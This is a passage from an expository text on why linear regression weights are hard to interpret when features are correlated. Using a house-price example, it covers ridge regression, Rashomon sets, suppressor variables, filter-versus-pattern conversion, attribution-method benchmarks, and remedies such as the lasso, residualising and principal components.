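where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Along each eigenvector, this replaces the factor 1/λ with 1/(λ + α). A direction with a large eigenvalue hardly changes, while one whose eigenvalue is well below α loses most of its influence.

In the house data with α = 0.1, the weight on the sum falls from 0.384 to 0.73 / 2.0 = 0.365. The weight on the difference is cut in half, from 0.700 to 0.07 / 0.2 = 0.350. The model becomes

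price = 0.715 × size + 0.015 × rooms

and R² falls to 0.633. The strange minus sign has gone, and the model now seems to show that the number of rooms is almost irrelevant. Other values of α give other impressions:

| α | Weight for size | Weight for rooms | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.084 | −0.316 | 0.659 |
| 0.01 | 1.019 | −0.254 | 0.658 |
| 0.05 | 0.841 | −0.092 | 0.648 |
| 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.015 | 0.633 |
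| 0.2 | 0.581 | 0.114 | 0.610 |

The rooms weight changes sign when α is about 0.09, and nothing in the housing market corresponds to that number.

Ridge regression does make the weights much more stable. With a penalty, the inflation factor of feature f becomes

sum over k of λₖ / (λₖ + α)² × (component of uₖ for feature f)²

In the house example, the inflation factor drops from 5.26 to 1.49 at α = 0.1. Sharma and colleagues derived a simple upper limit from this formula. The fraction λ / (λ + α)² peaks at 1/(4α), when λ equals α, and each feature's squared components add up to 1. The inflation factor therefore cannot exceed 1/(4α), however correlated the features are. An α of 0.025 keeps every factor at or below 10.

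In practice, the largest factor in a dataset was often close to this limit. This held for the two physics datasets over a wide range of α. The researchers found the same pattern in data on wine quality, body temperature, household energy use, online news and the El Niño climate cycle. They suggest 1/(4α) as a rough guide to how much penalty an analyst needs.

Refitting the physics models with α = 0.1 and the smaller samples made the weights fluctuate far less, and the alternating signs largely disappeared. The new weights mostly had the same signs as the features' plain correlations with the target. This is expected because, when α is very large, the formula reduces to w ≈ R/α, the correlations scaled down. Ridge weights fall between the least-squares weights and numbers an analyst could calculate one feature at a time, without a joint model. Some of the gain in readability therefore comes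 from discarding the joint model's information about features that are near-copies of each other.

The physicists warn mainly about the choice of α. Analysts normally pick the value that gives the best predictions on new data, but accuracy can stay almost the same over a range of α in which the weights change drastically. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, an earlier study by the same group (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports this pattern in a model with 276 features that describe the distances and angles between a particle and its neighbours. As α increased through several orders of magnitude, the relative sizes of the weights changed "chaotically" while accuracy stayed nearly constant. The order of the weights only began to settle at around α = 0.1, where accuracy also began to fall. Even then, too many features had sizeable weights for the model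 to be easy to interpret.

Sharma and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one α for interpretation. They also describe ridge regression in Bayesian terms, as least squares combined with a prior belief that the weights are probably close to zero. For 100 houses and α = 0.1, this means believing in advance that each weight is probably within about 0.18 of zero. Someone who holds that belief has a reason to choose this α, but most analysts adopt the penalty because it works.

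*Elliptical Insights* (2013), a geometric account of statistical methods, calls ridge regression a "popular (if questionable)" response to what is "essentially a data problem". The variance formula supports this view, because a weight's precision depends on the sum of the squared surpluses. A single house with a surplus of 2 therefore counts as much as about 21 typical houses. An analyst who can find small houses with many rooms and large ones with few will learn more about the rooms weight than she could by using any penalty. Physicists who study averages over neighbouring distances can't do this, because those features overlap by construction. Sharma and colleagues instead recommend using fewer features, for example with the lasso, a penalty that sets some weights to exactly zero. They are less keen on principal components, which replace the features with mixtures of them.

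### Many good models

Unstable weights are part of a wider problem, which is that many different models may describe the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling*, after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident.

Breiman's simplest example is a search for the best linear regression with five features out of 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting models have a squared error within 1% of the lowest. To illustrate what such near-ties might look like, he wrote out three equations, each of which "tells a different story about which variables are important". Together they use 14 different features, and the only one that appears twice has a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

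Breiman found the Rashomon effect in other kinds of models too. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He also connected the effect to instability, because when many models are nearly tied, a slight change in the data can change which one performs best. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the effect was one of his key arguments against statisticians who fit a model to learn what process generated the data, since they cannot tell which of the good models matches that process.

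The Rashomon set is the collection of all these models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it as every model in a chosen class whose expected error is at most ε higher than a reference model's, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

For linear models with squared error, plotting the two weights of each good house model fills an ellipse centered on (1.084, −0.316). The ellipse is 4.4 times as long as it is wide, and its long axis follows the soft mode, along which one weight rises as the other falls. Among models with at most 1% more error than the best one, the weight on rooms ranges from −0.450 to −0.182, so it is always negative. When the limit is 10%, the weight ranges from −0.739 to +0.108, so it can be negative or positive, although every model in the set has an R² of at least 0.625.

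*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves more generally that in ridge regression, the set of near-optimal weights is an ellipsoid whose volume depends on the features but not on the target. If some features are exact linear combinations of others and there is no penalty, the volume is infinite. An analyst can therefore tell from the correlation matrix alone, before choosing what to predict, how much the weights can vary at a given tolerance.

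Sampling error shrinks as N grows, so more data makes it easier to identify the best model. But the Rashomon set does not shrink to a point, because its size depends on ε. Fisher and colleagues see the set as the range of models that different analysts might reach through reasonable choices about how to measure, clean and select the data. Whether the worse models in the set can be ignored depends on whether the best model's small advantage would survive such choices, and a difference of 0.02 in R² often would not.

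### The range of a feature's importance

If good models differ in how much they rely on a feature, an analyst can report the range instead of picking one model. Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as a model's expected error after a feature's values are scrambled across the cases, divided by its expected error with the values intact. A reliance of 1 means scrambling makes no difference, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles the error. They then find the lowest and highest reliance among all the models in the Rashomon set, and call this range model class reliance.

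A linear model's reliance on a feature can be calculated from weights and covariances. The least-squares house model has a reliance of 1.6 on rooms and 7.9 on size. Among linear models with at most 10% more error, reliance on rooms ranges from 1, which means no reliance, to 3.7, and reliance on size ranges from 3.5 to 12.6. The data therefore establish that a good linear model has to use size, but leave open whether it has to use rooms.

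Fisher and colleagues point out that correlated features widen these ranges, because a model can get the same information from either one. Scrambling also creates rare combinations, such as tiny houses with twelve rooms, and the models' errors on those inflate the reliance values. They therefore propose a conditional version that scrambles a feature only among cases that match on the others. For the least-squares house model, this lowers the reliance on rooms to 1.1 and on size to 2.3. This version measures only the surplus part of each feature, and it can be hard to estimate when few cases match.

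Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, so they studied models that predict its violence score from public records of 3,373 defendants in Florida. Among the models that predicted the score nearly as well as their reference model, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges do not overlap, so all of these models relied more on the second group. This conclusion applies to COMPAS only if at least one of these models relies on each group as much as COMPAS does, including any reliance COMPAS has through related information missing from the records.

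This kind of result is more reliable than a reading of any single model, but it only compares groups of features. A separate range for each feature also doesn't show how the features trade off. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) addresses this by recording each good model's reliance on all the features together, so an analyst can see whether models that rely less on one feature rely more on another.

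These ranges are still computed from one dataset. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that importance measures over a whole Rashomon set can also be unstable when the data change slightly, because a new sample changes which models count as good.

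## Can a feature that says nothing about the target need a large weight?

The number of rooms has an odd weight in the house model, but it does at least correlate with price. A feature can also need a large weight when it has no relation to the target at all. Statisticians call it a suppressor if it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. (Some authors use the word more broadly and include features that have a relation of their own to the target.)

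### Subtracting the noise

The smallest example comes from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, consider two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The target is s. Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the best weights are 1 and −1, and the model makes no errors. The weights are equal in size, which suggests that both channels matter equally, but x₂ contains none of the signal.

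Suppose s and d are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. A model with only x₁ then has an R² of 0.5, a model with only x₂ has an R² of 0, and the model with both has an R² of 1. The separate R² values add up to less than the joint one here, whereas they added up to more in the house data, so additivity can fail in either direction.

The surplus calculation still gives the right weight. The part of x₂ that x₁ cannot predict is x₂ − 0.5 × x₁, which equals 0.5 × d − 0.5 × s. This surplus contains the signal with a minus sign. Among cases with the same x₁, a higher x₂ means that more of the reading is heartbeat and less is signal.

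In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and that the disease adds 20. A reading of 135 is then normal at age 70 but a sign of disease at age 30. The score "blood pressure − 0.5 × age" is 100 for every healthy person and 120 for every patient, so it identifies the disease perfectly. But someone who saw the negative weight on age might wrongly conclude that growing older protects against the disease.

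*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In the paper's invented data, 15% of patients have diabetes, which raises glucose by 40 units, and each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. A reading of 135 after an average breakfast of 60 grams means a 66% chance of diabetes. The same reading after 110 grams means a chance below 0.1%, because the breakfast explains nearly all of it. Carbohydrates therefore need a negative weight, even though eating more of them does not make a patient less likely to have diabetes.

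A suppressor can have the largest weight in the model. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two groups differ in their average x₁ but not in their average x₂, yet the best model gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The noise in x₂ is a weaker version of the noise in x₁, so x₂ needs a larger weight to cancel it. Including x₂ raises the correlation with group membership from 0.83 for x₁ alone to 0.92 for the weighted sum.

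Features can also be measurements taken at different times. A model that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may work better if it subtracts the activity just before the stimulus. That earlier activity then gets a large weight, although the brain cannot have responded yet.

A reader cannot tell from the weights alone whether a feature is a suppressor. If income and spending varied independently, the weights 1 and −1 would predict savings exactly, just as they recover the brain signal, but both features would be informative about savings. A reader has to know how the features are correlated to tell these cases apart, so the weight on x₂ fails the test of separate meaning.

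### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call a model's weights a filter, because they extract the signal from the measurements. A pattern instead describes how strongly, and with which sign, the signal shows up in each feature. The filter belongs to a backward model, which estimates the signal from the measurements. The pattern belongs to a forward model, which describes how the measurements arise from the signal:

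x = a × s + noise

Here x is the list of features and a is the pattern. In the two-channel example, the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0) because s appears at full strength in x₁ and not at all in x₂.

Whether people need the filter or the pattern depends on their purpose. Engineers building a device that lets paralysed patients communicate through brain activity need a good filter to read the signal accurately. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because relying on the filter might lead her to remove tissue that has nothing to do with the function she is treating and miss tissue that does.

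For a linear model with one output, a simple formula converts the filter into a pattern:

a = Cov(x)w / variance of the output

Cov(x) is the table of variances and covariances of the features, which is the correlation matrix C if the features are standardised. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying by the weights gives

x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

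x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

Each entry of Cov(x)w is the covariance of one feature with the model's output. The output is s, whose variance is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The suppressor, x₂, gets zero because the subtraction removes everything x₂ records from the output.

In the house model, the least-squares weights satisfy Cw = R, so multiplying them by C, as this conversion does, returns the features' plain correlations with price, 0.80 and 0.66. An analyst could have calculated these without fitting a model. The conversion also divides by the variance of the output, which rescales both numbers by the same factor.

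If the weights come from another method, the result no longer equals R exactly, but it can be close. The ridge weights for α = 0.1 were 0.715 and 0.015, very different from 1.084 and −0.316. Multiplying the ridge weights by C gives 0.73 and 0.66. The pattern is much more stable than the weights, at least in this example.

The brain-imaging study *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applied the conversion to its classifiers' weights to find which connections between brain regions were relevant.

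### Tests on data with known answers

Few people read the raw weights of a large model; they more often use attribution methods, which score each feature's importance. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested whether these methods also score suppressors as important, by creating data in which they knew where the signal was.

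They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 8-by-8-pixel images, each belonging to one of two classes. The class affected patches in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. With a strong enough signal, linear classifiers told the classes apart almost perfectly. The right half of the image contained no information about the class, so any importance a method assigned there was a false positive.

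The researchers scored each method by how reliably it ranked informative pixels above uninformative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patterns scored close to 1 when the signal was strong. Model reliance, the scrambling measure that Fisher and colleagues use, levelled off at around 0.6. So did LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to variations of that case. Model reliance also assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left, which held only the signal.

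Patterns score almost perfectly partly because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is statistically associated with the class, which is what a pattern measures. The low scores of the other methods are more informative, since many users assume that a highlighted feature is related to the target. It is unclear how often this assumption misleads people in practice. Wilming and colleagues write that the effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and probably varies a lot between fields.

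*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) explains why the methods differ by deriving formulas for their scores in a case with two features. The target is −1 or 1, x₁ is the target plus noise, and x₂ is only noise. If the two noises have correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best weight for x₂ is −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight for x₁. As long as the noises are correlated, the size of x₂'s weight grows without limit as s₂ approaches zero.

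| Method | What it measures | Credits the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Change in the output when one feature changes alone | Yes |
| Scrambling | Rise in error when a feature's values are shuffled | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output when every case gets the same value of a feature | Yes |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted around one case | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to a case that flips the decision | Yes |
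| M-plot | Average output among cases that really have a given value | No |
| Pattern | Covariance of a feature with the output | No |

For the house model, the partial dependence plot and the M-plot for rooms slope in opposite directions. The partial dependence plot averages predictions with every house, small or large, set to the same number of rooms, so it is a line with a slope of −0.316. The M-plot averages only over houses that actually have that number of rooms, and houses with more rooms are usually larger. If average size rises in a straight line with rooms, the M-plot's slope is 0.66.

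Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features, credited the suppressor in some versions and not in others.

Wilming and colleagues also analysed the common practice of checking an explanation by removing a supposedly important feature and seeing whether predictions get worse. In the two-channel example, setting the weight of x₂ to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and setting the weight of x₁ to zero raises it to 2. By this standard, the suppressor should get credit, so the pattern's value of zero for it is wrong.

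These two studies covered only linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to neural networks with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a linear model around one case, as LIME does, and then uses the training data near that case to convert the weights into a pattern.

They tested PatternLocal on datasets of 40,000 images, each 64 by 64 pixels, of simple shapes in noise. In some datasets they smoothed the noise, so that background pixels were correlated with pixels inside the shapes and could serve as suppressors. For each method, they measured how far its importance map was from the true location of the shapes. PatternLocal did best when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes could move and rotate, it beat the other attribution methods, but with smoothed noise,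 two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better.

Those filters use only the image and no information about the network, so a test they can win measures how well a method finds the shapes, which may differ from what the network computes. The filters did fail on example brain scans with artificial lesions, which lacked clear edges. The researchers also tuned each method's settings on images for which they already knew the right answer, which users with real data rarely have.

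### One question about the model, another about the data

Haufe and colleagues consider it a mistake to credit suppressors. Their 2026 paper states a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may call a feature important only if that feature is statistically related to the target. They argue that the usual purposes of explanations depend on this property. For example, a doctor who knows that a disease is unrelated to age might reject a good model because age has a high score. A bank customer might follow advice to change something that has no effect on whether people repay their loans.

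Auditors face a similar problem when a hiring model has a large weight on sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be subtracting a difference between men's and women's test scores that is unrelated to job performance. In the second case, the weight makes the output less dependent on sex. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in images. A model may use a watermark as a shortcut to the answer or only to remove unwanted variation, and attribution scores alone cannot show which.

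Haufe and colleagues blame the way researchers develop explanation methods. They say researchers invent an algorithm and show that its output looks sensible, without first defining what counts as a correct explanation. Haufe and colleagues want developers to start from what users need to know, turn that into a formal criterion, and use data with known answers to test whether methods meet it.

An obvious objection is that the model does use the suppressor. If the second channel breaks and transmits only zeros, the output becomes s + d and R² drops from 1 to 0. An engineer who trusted the pattern (1, 0) might save money on that channel. An explanation of how the model works would be wrong if it left out x₂. Haufe's group partly accepts this objection. Wilming and colleagues grant that a feature's influence on the output can matter for debugging, and the 2026 paper mentions developers who want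 to know which inputs they can safely remove.

Both sides can be right because one is asking about the model and the other about the data. The model's output depends on x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ carries information about the target. A single importance score cannot capture both facts. The difference between the two questions resembles Räz's distinction between understanding a model and using it to understand the world.

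The two questions are easy to mix up because "the output depends on x₂" can mean two things. If someone edits x₂ in a spreadsheet and leaves x₁ alone, the output falls by one for every unit added. But if the patient's heartbeat gets stronger, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the output stays the same, so across real cases the output is uncorrelated with x₂. The notion of a model "using" a feature seems clear enough as long as we specify whether x₁ stays fixed, though Haufe and colleagues think examples like this cast doubt on it.

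They also hold that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing about its training data. This is right if the aim is to explain why a feature has its weight, but not if the aim is only to calculate a prediction.

### What a pattern leaves out

A pattern describes the data and gives little information about the model's computation. Nobody could tell from (1, 0) that the model subtracts the second channel. A model with weights proportional to this pattern would have an R² of at most 0.5. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, a methods guide, recommends using converted models only for interpretation, not for predicting new brain responses.

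Patterns can also mislead about features that do carry information. In the house data, the pattern for rooms is positive, even though houses with more rooms are cheaper than others of the same size. In the flu example, vaccination had a weight of −4 in the model that included frailty, but its pattern would be positive because vaccinated people get flu slightly more often overall. The weight would be more useful to a patient deciding whether to get vaccinated.

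Another limitation is that patterns miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or 1 at random, and the target is their product. Neither feature is related to the target on its own, but together they determine it exactly. Martin and Haufe use a product of two features to argue that scoring features one at a time is not enough. (Their printed example uses the values 0 and 1, for which each feature does correlate with the product.)

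This is also a problem for the statistical association property, because an explanation that correctly named both features would violate it. Gjølbye and colleagues give a similar example with three features. The label depends on whether two signals have the same sign. Features x₁ and x₂ each contain one of the signals plus shared noise, and x₃ contains only the noise. PatternLocal assigns importance to x₁ and x₂ and none to x₃, which the researchers count as correct. But each feature on its own is unrelated to the label, so the property as stated would rule out assigning importance to any of them.

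## Can choosing or transforming the features make weights readable alone?

Most of the problems with weights described so far arise because features vary together. An analyst can try to prevent this before fitting the model by leaving features out, replacing them with uncorrelated versions, merging them, or collecting data in which they vary independently. Each remedy helps with at least one of the three tests (separate meaning, stability and additivity), but each also has a drawback.

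### Leaving a feature out

According to Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, one of the most common suggestions is to drop all but one of a set of highly correlated features. Without rooms, the house model becomes

price = 0.80 × size

and R² only falls from 0.659 to 0.640. In samples of 100 houses, the typical error of the size weight falls from 0.134 to 0.060. There is no other feature to hold fixed, so one can give the meaning of the weight without mentioning rooms. Additivity holds trivially because there is only one part.

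But the weight now reflects both a house's extra size and the extra rooms that usually come with it. The model gives two houses of the same size the same price, even if they have different numbers of rooms. The weight is also stable only across samples, since adding the number of rooms back as a feature returns it to 1.084.

*Dropping Highly Collinear Variables from a Model* argues that multicollinearity alone does not justify leaving out a feature. If removing it substantially changes the results for the feature a researcher cares about, it should usually stay. By this rule, the number of rooms should stay, since removing it cuts the weight on size by about a quarter. This is good advice for comparing houses with equal numbers of rooms, but someone who only wants to estimate prices from floor area loses very little by ignoring it.

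### Letting the lasso choose

The lasso, which Tibshirani proposed in 1996, chooses features automatically. It minimizes half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if its covariance with the errors the model makes without it is larger than λ. In the house example, with λ = 0.1, the size weight is 0.80 − 0.1 = 0.70. The covariance of rooms with the remaining errors is 0.66 − 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.03, which is less than λ, so rooms gets a weight of zero. The model's R² is 0.63.

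When two features are nearly identical, the lasso's choice between them can depend on tiny differences. Suppose the data contain two records of floor area, one from the seller and one from the tax office, that correlate at 0.99. In one sample they correlate with price at 0.80 and 0.79, and the lasso gives the seller's record a weight of 0.70 and the tax office's a weight of zero. If the two correlations are swapped in the next sample, the weights swap too.

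Many researchers had noticed this behavior, but Faletto and Bien believe they were the first to prove a precise version of it. In their setup, two features are equally good proxies for a hidden quantity, each equal to that quantity plus a little noise. A third feature has a slightly weaker effect of its own on the target. With enough data and little enough noise, the lasso almost always picks one of the two proxies first, with either equally likely, and the third feature second.

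This causes problems for stability selection, a method that reruns the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the features it selects most often. Different runs can select different proxies for the same signal, so each proxy looks less important than it is. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 cases with 100 features, including ten proxies for a strong hidden signal and ten features with weaker effects. The lasso selected the proxies less often than many of the weaker features, although any one proxy would have been a better predictor than any of the other features. A feature can therefore be relevant even if its weight is zero in a lasso model, or in most of the refits.

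Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, wanted a method that would select or reject correlated features together. They had gene data in mind. A study may measure thousands of genes in fewer than 100 samples, and genes in the same biological pathway can be highly correlated. The lasso might select only one gene from such a group, leaving readers unaware of the others. It also can't select more genes than there are samples.

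Their elastic net adds ridge regression's penalty on squared weights to the lasso's. If two identical features need a total weight of 0.70, the lasso has no unique solution, because the sum of absolute weights is 0.70 however the features share it. The sum of squares is smallest when each gets 0.35, so the elastic net splits the weight equally. Zou and Hastie also proved a limit on the difference between two features' weights when the weights have the same sign. The limit shrinks as the features' correlation approaches 1 or the penalty on squares grows.

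Adding a ridge penalty with α = 0.1 gives the two records of floor area weights of 0.378 and 0.287, before a final rescaling that Zou and Hastie use to undo some of the shrinkage. Swapping the two correlations now changes the weights much less. Size and rooms are less alike than the two records, and the elastic net with the same penalties still leaves rooms out.

The elastic net improves stability, but the nearly equal weights come from the penalty and are not evidence that the two features contribute equally. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) keeps the lasso but weights each feature according to a ranking of predictive power that accounts for correlations, to make the selection more repeatable. Even if the selection were perfectly repeatable, the chosen feature's weight would still partly reflect the features left out.

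### Residualising

An analyst can also keep all the information but remove the correlation. Residualising means replacing one feature with the part of it that another feature does not predict. If we keep size and replace rooms with surplus rooms, the house model becomes

price = 0.80 × size − 0.316 × surplus rooms

Substituting rooms − 0.90 × size for surplus rooms gives back the original formula, so every prediction is the same. But the features are now uncorrelated, so their R² values, 0.640 for size and 0.019 for surplus rooms, add up to the model's 0.659.

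We can equally well keep rooms and replace size with surplus size, which is size − 0.90 × rooms:

price = 0.66 × rooms + 1.084 × surplus size

This also gives the same predictions, but rooms now accounts for 0.436 of the variance and surplus size for 0.223. The number of rooms has gone from almost irrelevant to the more important feature, because whichever feature comes first is credited with everything the two share. Residualising restores additivity, but someone has to choose the order first.

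*What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does* (Wurm and Fisicaro, 2014) shows how this works with data on reading times. Ten people each read seven sentences. The two features, which correlate at 0.696, are the number of words in a sentence and the number of new arguments (roughly, people or things that it introduces).

| Features in the model | Seconds per word | Seconds per new argument |
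|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 0.437 | 1.512 |
| Both, unchanged | 0.317 | 0.664 |
| Both, words residualised | 0.317 | 1.512 |
| Both, new arguments residualised | 0.437 | 0.664 |

The three models with both features fit the data equally well. Residualising a feature leaves its own weight and standard error unchanged but changes the other feature's weight. The feature's own weight stays the same because, by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, it already described only the part of the feature that the other can't linearly predict. Some psycholinguists seem to have expected otherwise. Wurm and Fisicaro quote Cohen-Goldberg, who residualised a feature to make sure it had a "true effect" and then reported the same weight and standard error as before.

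One of Ambridge, Pine and Rowland's features had weights of −0.27, −0.28 and 0.00 in three age groups when it was the only feature, and +0.28, +0.17 and +0.60 when they residualised it and added a second one. The sign changed because they added the second feature. The weights would have been positive without residualising too, though they called the change a statistical quirk of that method.

The other weights can change a lot. *Environmentalism in the EU-28 context*, which relates the quality of government to energy efficiency, reports both versions of a model with three features. The weight on regulatory quality is 0.450 and R² is 0.564 in both. The weight on control of corruption rises from 0.022 to 0.164 and becomes statistically significant, and the weight on economic freedom goes from −0.142 to 0.090. Control of corruption looks important in the second version because its weight includes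 what it shares with regulatory quality.

Writers may also slip into calling the residual by the original feature's name. Wurm and Fisicaro found a paper that switched from "residual meaningfulness" to "meaningfulness" within one sentence. They also retell an example from Breaugh, who found that taller basketball players get more rebounds, but not once weight is held fixed. It is hard to say what a player's height means with his weight taken out. Surplus rooms are easier to picture, so this objection is stronger for some features than for others.

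Residualising both features against each other doesn't help. It removes both original features from the model, and in the house data their replacements, surplus rooms and surplus size, correlate at −0.90, as strongly as the originals did.

Wurm and Fisicaro conclude that residualising is not a useful remedy for collinearity. They are right if the goal is to discover what each feature does, because the analyst has to supply the order in which the features are residualised. But sometimes there is a good reason for a particular order. For example, if floor area influences the number of rooms and there are no hidden common causes, the ordered model gives the total causal effects of both features in one equation, which the original model did not.

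### Principal components

Principal components avoid the choice of order by treating the features symmetrically. They are the combinations given by the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, so they are uncorrelated with each other. For the houses they are

p₁ = (size + rooms) / √2, with variance 1.9

p₂ = (size − rooms) / √2, with variance 0.1

and the model becomes

price = 0.543 × p₁ + 0.990 × p₂

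Again, every prediction is the same. Dropping either component leaves the other's weight unchanged, and their R² values, 0.561 for p₁ and 0.098 for p₂, add up to the full model's R². p₂ has the larger weight but contributes less because it varies so little. Uncorrelated features also do not guarantee precise weights. With 100 houses, the typical error is 0.042 for p₁'s weight and 0.185 for p₂'s.

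The main drawback is that the new components can be hard to interpret. We can call p₁ "overall bigness" and p₂ "size beyond what the rooms would suggest" only because there are just two features. With dozens of features, each component is usually a mixture of all of them, and Sharma and colleagues warn that its physical meaning can be less clear than that of the original features.

The mixtures also depend on which features the analyst records. If the house data listed floor area twice, the first component would give floor area about twice as much total weight as rooms, even though the houses were the same. So the components can fail the stability test when the analyst changes the list of original features, although they pass it when she drops one of the components.

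Analysts often keep only the components with the most variance. For the houses, keeping only p₁ gives an R² of 0.561, which is worse than the 0.640 from size alone. The components are calculated without using the target, so the ones with the most variance may not be the best predictors.

### Treating a correlated block as one part

If the data can't separate two features, one option is to explain them together. Size and rooms then form one part of the model, which contributes 1.084 × size − 0.316 × rooms to a prediction. If the other features, such as distance to the nearest station, are uncorrelated with both, this part's meaning doesn't depend on them, and its R² adds to theirs.

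The block's combined effect is estimated quite reliably. When size and rooms both go up by one, the predicted price goes up by 0.768, with a typical error of only 0.060 for a sample of 100 houses. How the 0.768 divides between the two features is far less certain, because the difference between their weights is 1.400 with a typical error of 0.261. We can therefore be confident that bigger houses with more rooms cost more, but not about how much of the increase is due to the rooms.

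Faletto and Bien use blocks to solve the vote-splitting problem. Their method, cluster stability selection, counts how often the lasso selects at least one member of a block, so near-copies no longer split the vote. It then replaces the block with an average of its members. The average can weight all members equally, give more weight to those the lasso selected more often, or use only the one it selected most often.

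Averaging works well when the members are independent noisy measurements of the same thing. If ten such proxies each correlate at 0.9 with a hidden quantity, their average correlates with it at about 0.99. Faletto and Bien proved that the best average weights each proxy in inverse proportion to the variance of its noise. Averaging produces a single feature with a stable weight and a fairly clear meaning, such as academic ability measured by several tests.

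Averaging size and rooms, by contrast, loses the information that extra rooms at a given size go with lower prices, so their plain average has the same R² as p₁, 0.561. Averaging assumes that the differences between features in a group are noise, and a high correlation alone doesn't show that they are.

Someone also has to decide where a block ends. If A correlates strongly with B, and B with C, but A only moderately with C, there may be no natural boundary. And if a block is correlated with features outside it, its contribution depends on them, just as a single weight does. In the extreme case, the only block that can be explained separately is the whole model.

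### Making the features vary independently

All these remedies rearrange the information in the data. Collecting different data can add the missing cases, in which one feature changes and the others do not.

Suppose a developer could build houses to order, choosing size and rooms independently while keeping the spread of each feature the same as before. If the original equation and noise also hold for these houses, the fitted weights are still 1.084 for size and −0.316 for rooms on average. The weight on size now stays at 1.084 when we drop rooms from the model. Size accounts for 0.727 of the variance and rooms for 0.062, which add up to the full model's R² of 0.789. With 100 houses, the typical error of each weight is 0.058 instead of 0.134. The weights therefore pass all three tests, and the negative weight on rooms can be interpreted without considering size.

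More houses from the ordinary market would reduce only the sampling error. Near-collinearity also magnifies small mistakes in the model, as Winship and Western (2016) point out. Suppose something unmeasured, such as the age of the house, gives the noise a covariance of 0.02 with rooms and none with size. If size and rooms were uncorrelated, this would shift the rooms weight by 0.02. At a correlation of 0.90, it shifts the weight by 0.105, however many houses there are.

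Looking for existing unusual houses is cheaper than building them, but such houses may be very rare. If size and number of rooms follow a joint normal distribution, fewer than one house in 200,000 is at least one standard deviation above average in size and at least one below average in rooms. These houses may also be odd in other ways. For example, a small building with many rooms could be a student residence, and its price might reflect that. Only an experimenter who assigns the features herself can rule this out, and assigning them is also what justifies a causal reading.

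A factorial design tests every combination of the features' values, and the number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Wurm and Fisicaro mention a study of word recognition with 18 features, which would need 262,144 combinations even with only two values for each feature. Testing so few values also makes it hard to see curved effects, which the study found by using regression.

Sometimes the missing cases don't exist. Another study that Wurm and Fisicaro describe used nearly every English word that has one syllable and can't be divided into smaller meaningful parts. The features of these words are correlated, and researchers can't collect more such words. In the wage data, experience is calculated from age and education, so the three can't vary independently, whichever workers are chosen. Recording the years people actually worked would help, because some workers take time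 out to raise children or look for a job.

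## Can credit be divided among correlated features?

Often nobody can collect better data, so the features stay correlated, but people still want to know how much each one matters. They may ask how much of the house model's R² comes from size and how much from rooms, or why the model gave a particular house a high price. Answering either question requires dividing credit between the features. Statisticians have proposed many rules for this. The rules give the same answer when the features are uncorrelated, but otherwise they can differ even on whether a feature's share is positive or negative.

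### The term that belongs to neither feature

For standardised data and least-squares weights, R² equals the variance of the model's predictions. The prediction is a sum of two terms, so its variance has three parts:

variance of predictions = w₁² + w₂² + 2 × (correlation of the features) × w₁ × w₂

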